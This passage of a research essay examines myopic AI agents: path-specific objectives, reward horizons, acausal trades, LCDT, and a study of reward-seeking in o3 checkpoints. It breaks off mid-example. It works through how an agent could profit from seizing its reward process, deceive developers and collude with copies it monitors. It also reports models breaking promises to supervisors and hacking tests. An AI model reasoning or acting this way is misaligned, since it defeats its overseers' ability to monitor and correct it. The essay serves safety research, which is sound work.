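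In one demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. With the ordinary reward, the agent pushes them in. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path even after a push. The short route then earns nothing in that calculation, so the agent takes the long route and earns 1. The researchers intend this lower score because they assume that the reward leaves out something people care about. The designers could simply add a penalty for pushing people in this case, but the method is for cases where they can't specify the penalty.

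The second demonstration used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Farquhar and colleagues marked readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, because they assumed that a recommender may earn loyalty through good recommendations but shouldn't try to change what people like. Over 100 runs, the method slowed the change in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as fast as before. Context swapping, the method Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed the change in interests at first but eventually led to more of it, because it also made the recommender more accurate.

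Readers' interests still changed under the path-specific objective. In this simulation, readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests somewhat.

### Choosing what counts as undisturbed

To hold tastes at their baseline, developers have to decide what the baseline is. Farquhar and colleagues describe three options. The simplest is to freeze the delicate state at its current value, which is reasonable if it wouldn't have changed much anyway. The second is to write a rule for how the state changes on its own. The third, which they consider the most principled, is to choose a trustworthy default policy and simulate what would have happened under it.

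These options can lead to different recommendations. Suppose item D is an introduction to chess that holds the viewer for 3 minutes and makes the app's other chess videos easier to follow. Meanwhile, a friend in the room is talking the viewer into taking up the game. If the developers freeze tastes at the start of the session, D adds 3 minutes from the other chess videos, and its total of 6 is below item A's 7. If they let the viewer's interest in chess grow as it would have under the friend's influence, D adds 6 minutes instead, and its total of 9 is above A's. A's total stays at 7 because the viewer can't follow the other chess videos without the introduction.

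Both baselines exclude the app's own influence, but only one includes the friend's. If another company's recommender had interested the viewer in chess, the developers would also have to decide whether to count that interest as undisturbed. In the news simulation, the default policy recommended topics at random, so "undisturbed" interests were those of someone who reads a random feed rather than someone who never opens the app.

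Even when developers agree on a baseline, they may not be able to calculate the score. They never see a viewer watch item B without B changing the viewer's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects within a single time step, experiments can't measure path-specific effects of this kind. Developers need a simulator or additional assumptions.

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) showed how this can go wrong in an earlier version of the idea. In their example, a mobile game can match a new player with a stronger opponent who carries either a longsword or a mace that is equally good but flashier and more expensive. A player who loses to the mace overrates it and buys it, while one who loses to the longsword buys the longsword. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers tell the algorithm to predict purchases as if players still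 ranked the weapons equally.

However, a player who loses to the mace also starts to learn how to use one. Every player in the data who has learned this also overrates the mace, so the algorithm can't distinguish whether the skill or the opinion explains the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the skill, resetting the player's opinion doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps choosing the opponent with the mace. The designers could also reset the skill if they thought of it. One reader pointed out that repeating this for every such variable would gradually make the algorithm worse at the job it was built for.

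### Influence on preferences and the length of the episode

Some researchers recommend short horizons to keep AI systems from manipulating people, while others have found that a longer horizon can help. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why both can be right. They model a person's preferences as a reward function that can change over time, and say that a system influences those preferences if they develop differently than they would have had the system done nothing.

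In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's opinion at the time, showing him the material totals −100 over a one-step episode, 0 over two steps and +100 over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person can switch once, irreversibly, between two sets of preferences. If the system can score more per step in the long run after the switch than it ever could without it, a sufficiently long horizon makes the switch optimal.

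A short horizon also prevents some influence. If manipulating someone takes ten steps, a system can't complete the manipulation during training with a five-step horizon.

Clickbait, by contrast, gets more engagement now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system with a one-step horizon always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

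Even a one-step episode isn't safe if the person judges the result after the system has influenced them. If Bob rates the result after seeing the conspiracy theories, he gives +100, so the system has an incentive to show them at once. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is similar, because people rate an answer after reading it. This gives the chatbot an incentive to win them over by flattering them or hiding information.

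Most people would say that Bob's original preferences should count and his later ones shouldn't. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. Suppose the numbers describe an adult who hates the idea of reading lessons but, after his first, is glad of every later one. The time steps, rewards and effects of each action are identical in both stories, so a rule that uses only these can't permit the reading lessons while forbidding the conspiracy theories.

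The paper compares eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and finds problems with all of them. One rule uses the preferences a person has at the start. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him one, although he now rates every further step at −10.

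Another rule judges actions by the preferences people would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues list the path-specific method as an approach of roughly this kind. The rule allows preferences to change naturally, but Derek would keep wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the system still pushes him into a life he will hate. The rule also gives no credit for improving on what would have happened anyway, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

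The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rules out both the conspiracy theories and the reading lessons, and the system does nothing in either case.

An agent that could seize control of its own reward faces a calculation much like the one about Bob. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest work earns 10 points a day, while taking over the reward process takes 20 days without reward and then lets the agent give itself 50 points a day. Honest work earns more in a five-day episode (50 points to 0), but the takeover earns more in a 30-day episode (500 points to 300). The takeover becomes the better plan once the episode is longer than 25 days, which is Carlsmith's concern about month-long episodes.

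Developers could mark the reward process as delicate, which would remove this incentive at any episode length if they did it correctly. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals to prevent tampering with rewards amount to this. But the developers would need to identify every part of the reward process, including the sensors, the computers and perhaps the people who enter the scores.

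### Why indifference is not harmlessness

An agent that ignores everything after its episode ends has no reason to sabotage what happens later, but it also has no reason to preserve what people will need then. Suppose an agent orders supplies for a clinic, and its episode ends on Friday evening. Every box it orders lowers its reward that week, and a box that a patient will need on Saturday adds nothing. The agent therefore lets the insulin run out on Friday night. A perfectly myopic agent would do the same, without deceiving anyone or trying to gain power.

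The developers can fix this with a penalty for having too little insulin on Friday evening. That penalty puts a judgment about Saturday into Friday's reward, and the developers also need to decide which other supplies matter and how much of each is enough.

Marking the insulin as delicate would make things worse, because the agent's score would then assume that the clinic had its baseline supply, whatever the agent had done. The agent couldn't gain by changing the supply, but it also wouldn't lose by using it up on Wednesday. In the ice-cream example, if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way to the cone. Farquhar and colleagues often want this kind of flexibility, but the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

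Side effects can also be as large as deliberate ones. Suppose item B in the video app held the viewer for 6 minutes instead of 4. B would then beat the alternative by 6 minutes to 5 on its own, and by 8 to 7 over the session with tastes at their baseline. The agent would recommend B for the viewing time B itself brings, but the viewer's tastes would change just as much as if the agent had set out to change them. In the discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's post, the researchers behind control incentives agreed that removing the incentive doesn't prevent the influence. They had renamed it an "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than they had acknowledged, because an agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

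Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions. But they also consider a person who happens to be most interested in content that would radicalize them. A recommender that just looks for interesting content would then do harm without any incentive to change the person's beliefs. The researchers say that stability is hard to prove and is a matter of degree. Anyone assessing it also has to decide which side effects would be harmful.

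### Whether a short list of values is enough

Stuart Armstrong has argued that this kind of judgment is unavoidable. He and Levinstein had earlier tried to define "low impact" in general terms, so that a powerful AI wouldn't change the world extensively even if someone gave it a dangerous goal (*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, 2017). In a later post, *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong explains why he came to think that purely formal definitions don't work.

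He imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light, and the fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light. Starting a war is obviously a large impact. But suppose someone's utility function assigns +100 to an hour with no yellow light in the room and an astronomically large negative number to an hour with one. By that standard, starting the war is the low-impact choice. The utility function is absurd, but to exclude it you have to say something about which utility functions are reasonable.

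Armstrong makes the same objection to less artificial proposals. One measured an AI's impact by checking whether it preserved vases and avoided irreversible changes. Armstrong replied that every physical change is irreversible, and asked why the AI should preserve the vases rather than the convection currents in the air. People care about vases, not convection currents, so a definition that protects the vases already contains some human values. He thinks the same is true of corrigibility and of some proposals for AIs that only answer questions, and he warns that the values may be hidden in a model's assumptions. The list of delicate states and the choice of baseline are such assumptions.

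A reader of the post agreed that you would need to define the right utility function to get the chance of failure below one in a billion, but thought informal reasoning could be enough for ordinary confidence. Researchers in other fields get good results in the cases that matter, despite theorems showing that no method works in every possible case. An AI that has learned to describe the world in sensible terms probably won't treat a yellow light as a catastrophe. The reader was less hopeful about impact measures, which seemed either to allow catastrophes or to prevent the AI from doing anything useful.

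Armstrong concedes much of this. He says that choosing values for a low-impact AI is "strictly easier" than writing down everything people value, because people with very different moral and political views would agree that an AI shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't worry about convection currents. He disagrees with the reader mainly about how hard the remaining work is. Based on his own failed attempts, he suspects that specifying these limited values is much harder than the rest of the problem.

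The reader's position seems right for many physical effects. Developers don't need a theory of the good to forbid an agent from pushing people into rivers or to require enough insulin for the weekend. They can write a crude, cautious list and add to it when they find an omission. But each item needs the right kind of protection. The insulin needs a penalty or a minimum level, while the path-specific method may suit readers' interests, because nobody knows what reward to assign to them.

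It is harder to agree on which effects an agent may have on what people want. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Developers who wanted to protect her preferences would still have to decide which request the assistant should follow. Farquhar and colleagues' method depends on such decisions. They list the choice of what to treat as delicate among its limitations and call it "a complicated ethical decision".

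## How reasoning about copies and simulations can defeat myopia

So far, an agent has influenced things outside its episode only by causing them. It can also have a reason to act based on what its choice implies about things it doesn't cause. If two agents reason in the same way, each can infer something about the other's choice from its own, even if they never interact. This *acausal influence* could lead an agent to help agents in other episodes, even though it values only the reward in its own. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger describe how this might happen when agents reason alike, when an agent doesn't know which episode it is in, or when it suspects it is a simulation. What the agent does depends partly on its *decision theory*, the rule it uses to make a choice given its beliefs and goals.

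### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers compare decision theories using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), you can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. Someone who can predict your choice put $1,000,000 in the opaque box beforehand if they expected you to take it alone, and left it empty if they expected you to take both.

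*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would cause. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case, so a causal reasoner takes both.

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by the outcome you should expect given that you have taken it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box, as it would with any predictor that is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

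Under *updateless decision theory*, you follow the policy that would have been best to adopt before you learned anything about your situation. *Functional decision theory* usually reaches the same answers by treating your choice as the result of a calculation that the predictor has also carried out. Both recommend taking one box. They differ from evidential decision theory when you already know the outcome. If both boxes are transparent and you can see the million, an evidential reasoner takes both boxes, because taking one no longer changes what it expects to find. An updateless reasoner still takes one, because people with that policy are the ones who find the million.

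*Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes such problems as cases where the world contains several pieces shaped roughly like the agent. It presents the idea of treating an exact copy of yourself as fully under your "logical control", so that when you choose for yourself, you also choose for the copy. The agents in a series of training episodes may be near-copies of one another, so the same idea could apply to them.

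### Refraining because similar agents refrain

In the button example, pressing gives an agent +1 in its own episode and costs the next episode's agent 10. The present agent's total reward therefore depends on the previous agent's choice as well as its own:

| | Agent presses | Agent refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Previous agent refrained | 1 | 0 |
| Previous agent pressed | −9 | −10 |

In either row, pressing earns 1 more than refraining. But if the two agents are sure to choose alike, only two of the four outcomes are possible. Either both press and the present agent gets −9, or both refrain and it gets 0, so refraining is better by 9. The agent doesn't need to care about its successor to reach this conclusion, because the calculation doesn't include the 10 points it saves its successor.

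Xu and Hubinger call this reasoning *superrationality*. They first present it as a deal in which each agent agrees to refrain if and only if the previous one did. The agents can't actually negotiate, but if each knows that the others reason as it does, they may act as though they had made the deal. At one point the post says that such agents accept the reasoning and "press the button", which is a slip, because the argument requires them to refrain.

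The agents don't have to be exact copies. Let q be the probability that the previous agent made the same choice as the present one. The expected rewards are:

- Pressing: 1 − 10q
- Refraining: −10(1 − q)

Refraining is better when q is above 0.55. At q = 0.9, for example, pressing is worth −8 and refraining −1.

A causal reasoner rejects this argument. The previous agent's choice is already fixed, like the contents of the opaque box, so pressing adds 1 whatever that agent chose. An evidential reasoner could reply that agents who think this way all end up with −9. The causal reasoner would answer that they get −9 because their predecessors pressed, and that refraining would have left them with −10.

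The first agent has no predecessor, so it gets 1 for pressing and 0 for refraining. Even an evidential reasoner presses if it knows it is first. This can stop all the later agents from cooperating. If the second agent knows its position, it can work out that the first one pressed. It then expects to lose 10 points whatever it does, so it presses too, and the third agent can reason the same way about the second.

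Agents can still cooperate if they don't know their positions. If an agent gives probability f to being first and is sure that any predecessor chose as it does, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 10(1 − f), so it refrains unless it is more than 90 percent sure that it is first. An updateless agent might refrain even when it knows that it is first, if it chooses its policy by averaging over all the positions it might have had. With 100 agents, a policy of always refraining gives each of them 0. A policy of pressing only when first gives the first agent 1 and the second −10, an average of −0.09 across all 100.

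The argument therefore works only if an agent's reward depends on what similar agents did earlier and the agent treats its own choice as evidence about theirs. The agent must also either be unsure of its position in the sequence or follow a policy chosen without regard to that position.

To apply this to deception, we also need to know what the agents would trade. Xu and Hubinger suggest existence, because a model that fails to deceive its developers might receive a large training update that replaces it with something different. They also suggest deployment, which is unlikely for any one agent but could be worth a great deal to it. But a model in training that wants its later self to reach deployment already values something beyond its current episode, so it isn't myopic to begin with. The trade threatens myopia only if each agent wants reward in its own episode and some of those episodes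 take place in deployment.

### Not knowing which episode this is

An agent can also act for others because it doesn't know which of them it is. Researchers call uncertainty about one's place among the observers that might exist *anthropic uncertainty*. Xu and Hubinger change the button so that pressing it takes ten points from every agent after step 1,000, and suppose that the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If p is the probability that it comes after step 1,000, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 10p, so the agent refrains once p exceeds 10 percent.

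This calculation works for a causal reasoner too, as long as an agent after step 1,000 is also penalized for its own press. That agent gets +1 and −10 in the same step, but doesn't know in advance whether it will be penalized. If the penalty reached only other agents, a causal reasoner would press, and the argument would again depend on superrationality.

The value of p depends on how long the agent thinks the series is and how it divides its probability among the steps. If it expects 10,000 steps and thinks it is equally likely to be at any of them, p is 90 percent and pressing is worth −8. If it expects 1,100 steps, p is about 9 percent and pressing is worth slightly more than 0. With equal probabilities, the agent presses only if it expects fewer than about 1,111 steps. An agent that can read a step counter doesn't need these estimates, and it presses at every step up to the thousandth.

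Xu and Hubinger also give a version without a long series of agents. Alice and Bob are myopic agents playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell shows Alice's reward and then Bob's:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the game swaps their actions, so that Alice gets the reward for what Bob tried to do and Bob gets the reward for what Alice tried to do. If Alice cooperates and Bob defects, Alice gets −1 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 0.5. The same goes for Bob. The expected rewards become:

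| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Alice now does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. The original table is a weak form of the dilemma, because Alice gets −1 against a defector whether she cooperates or not. In the usual form, she would lose more by cooperating. If we lower the reward for cooperating against a defector from −1 to −2, the averages of 0.5 become 0, and cooperating is still better. With the original rewards, any chance of a swap above one in three is enough.

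Xu and Hubinger compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Selfish people may then choose rules that help everyone. Alice likewise cares only about her own reward, but doesn't know whether it will be for her action or Bob's. The example doesn't involve the future, and Xu and Hubinger acknowledge relying on an intuition that defecting is the more myopic choice. They suggest that a model unsure whether it is in training or deployment might similarly deceive its developers, if it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so.

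It can also be unclear how much an episode includes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay about AI systems that pursue reward or something close to it, defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward with the current action. This set doesn't have to match one transcript. If developers reward a model separately for confessing that it cheated, the confession belongs to a different episode from the cheating. Work from many transcripts can also belong to one episode if it determines a shared reward.

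A deployed model may have to guess what its episode is, or whether it has one. It might act as though it were still in training, since it can't rule that out. It might also treat its whole deployment as one long episode. Redwood Research warns that taking over would then be a much more plausible way to get reward. Developers may know exactly which actions shared a reward during training, but the model acts on its own belief about this.

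### An agent that may be a simulation

The last of Xu and Hubinger's arguments uses two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent facing these buttons might reason that it already exists, so it should press STOP. But the previous agent may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. The previous agent gains 10 only if its successor defers, so it has a reason to let only successors that defer exist. If the present agent is inside the simulation, pressing DEFERENCE could cause it to exist.

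Xu and Hubinger call this a *counterfactual mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. The predictor asks you for $100 if it lands tails, and gives you $10,000 if it lands heads, provided they predicted that you would pay on tails. The coin has landed tails, so you gain nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless reasoner pays.

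Xu and Hubinger don't say how much existing is worth to the agent, and the argument depends on it. Let s be the probability that the agent is a simulation and V the value of coming to exist. If the agent is real, pressing STOP earns it 2 more than pressing DEFERENCE. If it is a simulation and its rewards there don't count, pressing DEFERENCE gains it V. The agent defers when

sV > 2(1 − s)

V has to be more than 2 if the agent has a 50 percent chance of being a simulation, and more than 18 if the chance is 10 percent. If the agent only ever chooses between these buttons, an agent that comes to exist by deferring will get −1 when it defers for real, so V is −1 and the agent never has a reason to defer. For deferring to be worthwhile, existing has to bring the agent some further benefit, and for a myopic agent that benefit has to arrive within its own episode.

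The previous agent might be able to predict its successor's choice by reasoning about it, without running a simulation. The successor can then be certain that it is real, and its choice depends more on its decision theory. A causal reasoner presses STOP. An evidential reasoner does the same, because it already knows that it exists and deferring would not be evidence of a better outcome. An updateless reasoner may still defer, since agents with a policy of deferring are the ones that come to exist.

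Xu and Hubinger worry about a deployed model that reasons about whether it would exist if it didn't defer to its earlier versions. It might conclude that it should act on those versions' goals, especially if it can do so partially and without giving up much. Goals that developers thought training had removed would then return.

Carlsmith raised another possibility, which Redwood Research also calls speculative. A myopic AI might believe that a future AI that has already taken over is simulating it and will reward it for helping with the takeover. The myopic AI would still pursue reward in its current episode, but it would believe that the future AI decides what earns reward.

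### Whether training removes these trades

An agent earns 1 less by refraining from pressing the button than by pressing it. A training process that compares the two actions within an episode therefore discourages refraining, just as in the daily dilemma it discourages giving. One reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* expects policy gradient methods to teach reward-seeking agents to refuse counterfactual muggings too, if developers train them in similar enough environments.

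This pressure stops when training stops. If a deployed model accepts a trade and loses reward as a result, it isn't corrected unless developers keep training it. If training never included a choice like the button, it also never discouraged refraining.

Some trades raise reward during training, so training encourages them. The button example doesn't represent these trades well, because the agent loses a point by refraining. A model that hides a bad goal and behaves well usually earns more reward than one that reveals it. The reader of Xu and Hubinger's post has a similar concern about agents that suspect they are in a simulation. During training, pleasing the imagined simulator probably requires the same behaviour as earning the real reward, so training may discourage this kind of reasoning only weakly or not at all.

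Bell and colleagues studied what learners do when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. They examined *value-based* learners, such as Q-learning, which keep a score for each action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box, but not which choice it will make on a given occasion. The average rewards, in arbitrary units, are:

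- Taking one box: 10p
- Taking both boxes: 5 + 10p

For any probability p of taking one box, taking both yields 5 more than taking one. But the policy yields 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is always to take one box, which yields 10, compared with 5 for always taking both.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy while continuing to try every action, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available to an agent with that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's scores become accurate and that it comes to pick the highest-scoring actions. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. An agent that nearly always takes one box will occasionally try taking both, find the million and the extra thousand, and learn to take both more often. As it does, the predictor stops filling the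 box.

The same reasoning applies to the button if we treat the previous agent's choice as a random draw from the present agent's policy. If r is the probability of pressing, then pressing earns 1 − 10r on average and not pressing earns −10r. Always pressing is the only ratifiable policy, even though it earns −9 and never pressing earns 0. A learner of this kind would therefore act like a causal reasoner without a theory of causes.

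The theorem leaves some exceptions. A learner that stops exploring can settle on taking one box, because it never finds out that taking both would pay more. Other learners never settle on a policy. In one of the paper's examples, Death predicts which of two cities you will go to and waits for you there. The best policy is to choose at random with equal probability, but a learner that nearly always picks its highest-scoring action can't do this, so it never settles. The cooperating Q-learning agents that Krueger and colleagues observed are also consistent with the theorem if they hadn't settled. Bell and colleagues didn't study policy gradient methods.

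*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports, by contrast, that simple learners facing Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma learned the choice with the highest expected utility. It suggests adding techniques from causal decision theory for cases where this is undesirable. The set-up may explain the difference. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor foresees each actual choice with a fixed accuracy. The learner usually gets the million when it takes one box and misses it when it takes both, so it learns to take one.

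An agent's choice can also depend on who assigns its reward. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent's behavior then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate expected utility. If an evidential overseer scored pressing the button and refraining by the reward an agent can expect after each choice, pressing would score −9 and refraining 0. A purely causal agent would refrain to get the higher score, and training on those scores would reinforce that choice.

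Developers might also want one copy of a model to monitor another for misbehaviour. If the monitor cares only about reward in its own episode, Redwood Research expects it to report any misbehaviour it sees, because staying silent brings no benefit and might reduce its reward. A superrational monitor could instead stay silent, reasoning that the other copy would do the same for it if their positions were reversed. Even an ordinary reward-seeker might let an attack through if the other copy persuades it that it will be rewarded after a takeover.

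### How far current models seek reward

Xu and Hubinger assume that the agent's utility equals its reward. If a model's utility depends on something else, it may have no reason to make a trade that brings it more reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested how far models pursue reward. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the process that scores its output, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

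Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put these two goals in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on made-up documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, this counts as evidence of reward-seeking.

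The contrast with another party is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too. The researchers used training documents instead of instructions in a prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. The documents described what people and graders prefer, but never how AI models behave, so that a model couldn't copy the behaviour.

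The researchers applied this method to four *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a training run focused on capabilities and had received no safety training. The researchers tested three harmless choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

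They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can complete the task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this. The percentages show how often the model broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
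|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also responded more strongly than the early one in a task where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time, but on three other evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to *reward hack* by editing the tests that scored their code. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in a version of Kimi K2.5.

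These results support the assumption that training can produce reward-seeking models, but they don't show how common such models are among released systems. The trend comes from one training run of a model that OpenAI released in 2025, and most of the tasks were short. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from newer models. For example, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

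The study doesn't show that these models are myopic. Its definition covers both models that value reward for its own sake and models that pursue it to gain influence later, and the tests can't distinguish them. The researchers also didn't offer a model a trade with its copies or give it a reason to think it was a simulation. The first assumption in Xu and Hubinger's arguments has some experimental support, but the claim that a reward-seeking model would reason in the ways they describe is still a conjecture.

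### What a limit on values leaves open

An agent that refrains from pressing the button for any of these reasons can still meet the definition of myopia. It gives no weight to reward outside its own episode, but its beliefs about agents in other episodes, its own position, or who is running it lead it to act in a way that benefits those agents. Developers therefore can't rule out this behavior by limiting only what an agent values.

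Designers could add a requirement that the agent ignore acausal links, and researchers have proposed decision theories for this purpose. But ignoring such links isn't always desirable. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses between a careful and a more aggressive style each day. If other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, careful driving looks better, because it prevents accidents and makes the trip only slightly longer. Once many such cars are on the road and other drivers know they are careful, those drivers cut them off more often, so trips take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

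Other drivers cut the car off because they already expect it to drive carefully, not because of its choice today. A car that considers only the effects of today's choice therefore keeps driving carefully and getting cut off, whereas one that considers its whole policy might drive more aggressively so that people learn to give way. Developers who prefer the second car have to decide how much risk to other road users is acceptable in exchange for shorter trips.

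## Decision theories designed to keep an agent myopic

If an agent can act for the sake of other episodes without valuing them, designers could try to limit how it reasons as well as what it values. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests giving the agent a *dumb decision theory*, one that makes it bad at the kinds of reasoning that undermine myopia. Such an agent would meet five requirements:

1. It defects against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
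2. It cheats on acausal deals. It pretends to accept, then goes back on the agreement, and it can't bind itself in advance.
3. It never reasons about which of several possible observers it might be, because it always thinks it knows who it is.
4. It never accepts a counterfactual mugging.
5. It never turns itself into an agent that breaks these rules, and never builds one.

One reader felt "a sense of doom" at the idea of controlling increasingly capable AIs by keeping them dumb in a few important ways. The reply was that such an agent is dumb only by our standards. It could think that agents that make acausal trades are giving up reward for nothing.

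### Why causal decision theory isn't enough

Xu and Hubinger think causal decision theory already meets the requirements about copies, acausal deals and counterfactual muggings, but say only that it might meet the one about possible observers. It can fail that requirement in the case of the button that penalizes every agent after step 1,000, because a causal reasoner won't press the button if it thinks it may well be past that step. Causal decision theory specifies how an agent should choose given its beliefs, but not what it should believe about its own position.

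The same reader thought this requirement was badly worded, because an agent can be certain who it is and also certain that it is in a simulation. Designers would need the agent to believe something more specific, roughly that humans created it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist. The reader doubted that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

Causal decision theory fails the last requirement. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a familiar argument that the theory's followers tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money than evidential reasoners do. A causal reasoner can anticipate this. Suppose it learns in the morning that a predictor with 99 percent accuracy will examine it at noon and then fill the boxes. If it stays as it is, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself before noon to take only one box, it can expect $990,000.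 Because the rewrite causes the prediction, a causal reasoner has a causal reason to make it and should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do so.

The same rewrite would not help at one o'clock, because the boxes are already full or empty by then. The causal reasoner therefore has a reason to become an agent that takes one box if the predictor examines it after the change, and both if the predictor examined it earlier. It could also build a separate agent that behaves this way and send that agent instead.

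Limiting the agent's values to one episode removes some of these incentives. If the money arrives in a later episode, the agent has no reason to prepare for it. In the original button example, rewriting itself can't undo what the previous agent did, so the agent gains nothing. The incentive to rewrite itself remains when the rewrite and its payoff both fall within one episode, or when the agent's values extend further than its developers think. Another reader of the post thought it would be hard to guarantee that the agent's values stay limited to one episode, because long-term values seem likely to prevail when a model reasons for a long time.

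### How LCDT cuts the links to other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) modifies causal decision theory to address both this problem and deception. The L stands for "lonely". The agent models its situation as a causal graph in which some nodes are tagged as agents' decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last link in every path from its own decision to another agent's decision. Its own future decisions count as other agents' decisions. It then applies causal decision theory to the altered graph.

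The agent still needs some expectation about what the other agents will do. It starts with a *prior* over its own choice, meaning the probability it gives to each of its actions before deciding, and works out how others would behave on average given that prior. Let P(h | a) be the probability that a person does h after the agent does a, let π(a) be the prior, and let U(a, h) be the resulting utility. The two theories then score an action as follows:

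- Causal decision theory: Σₕ P(h | a) U(a, h)
- LCDT: Σₕ P*(h) U(a, h), where P*(h) = Σₐ′ π(a′) P(h | a′)

In the second formula, the person's behaviour no longer depends on the action the agent is considering.

As an invented example, suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and its utility is the number of kilograms of tomatoes picked this week. Two paths lead from its decision to the harvest:

- Decision → heater → harvest
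- Decision → gardener's choice to work overtime → harvest

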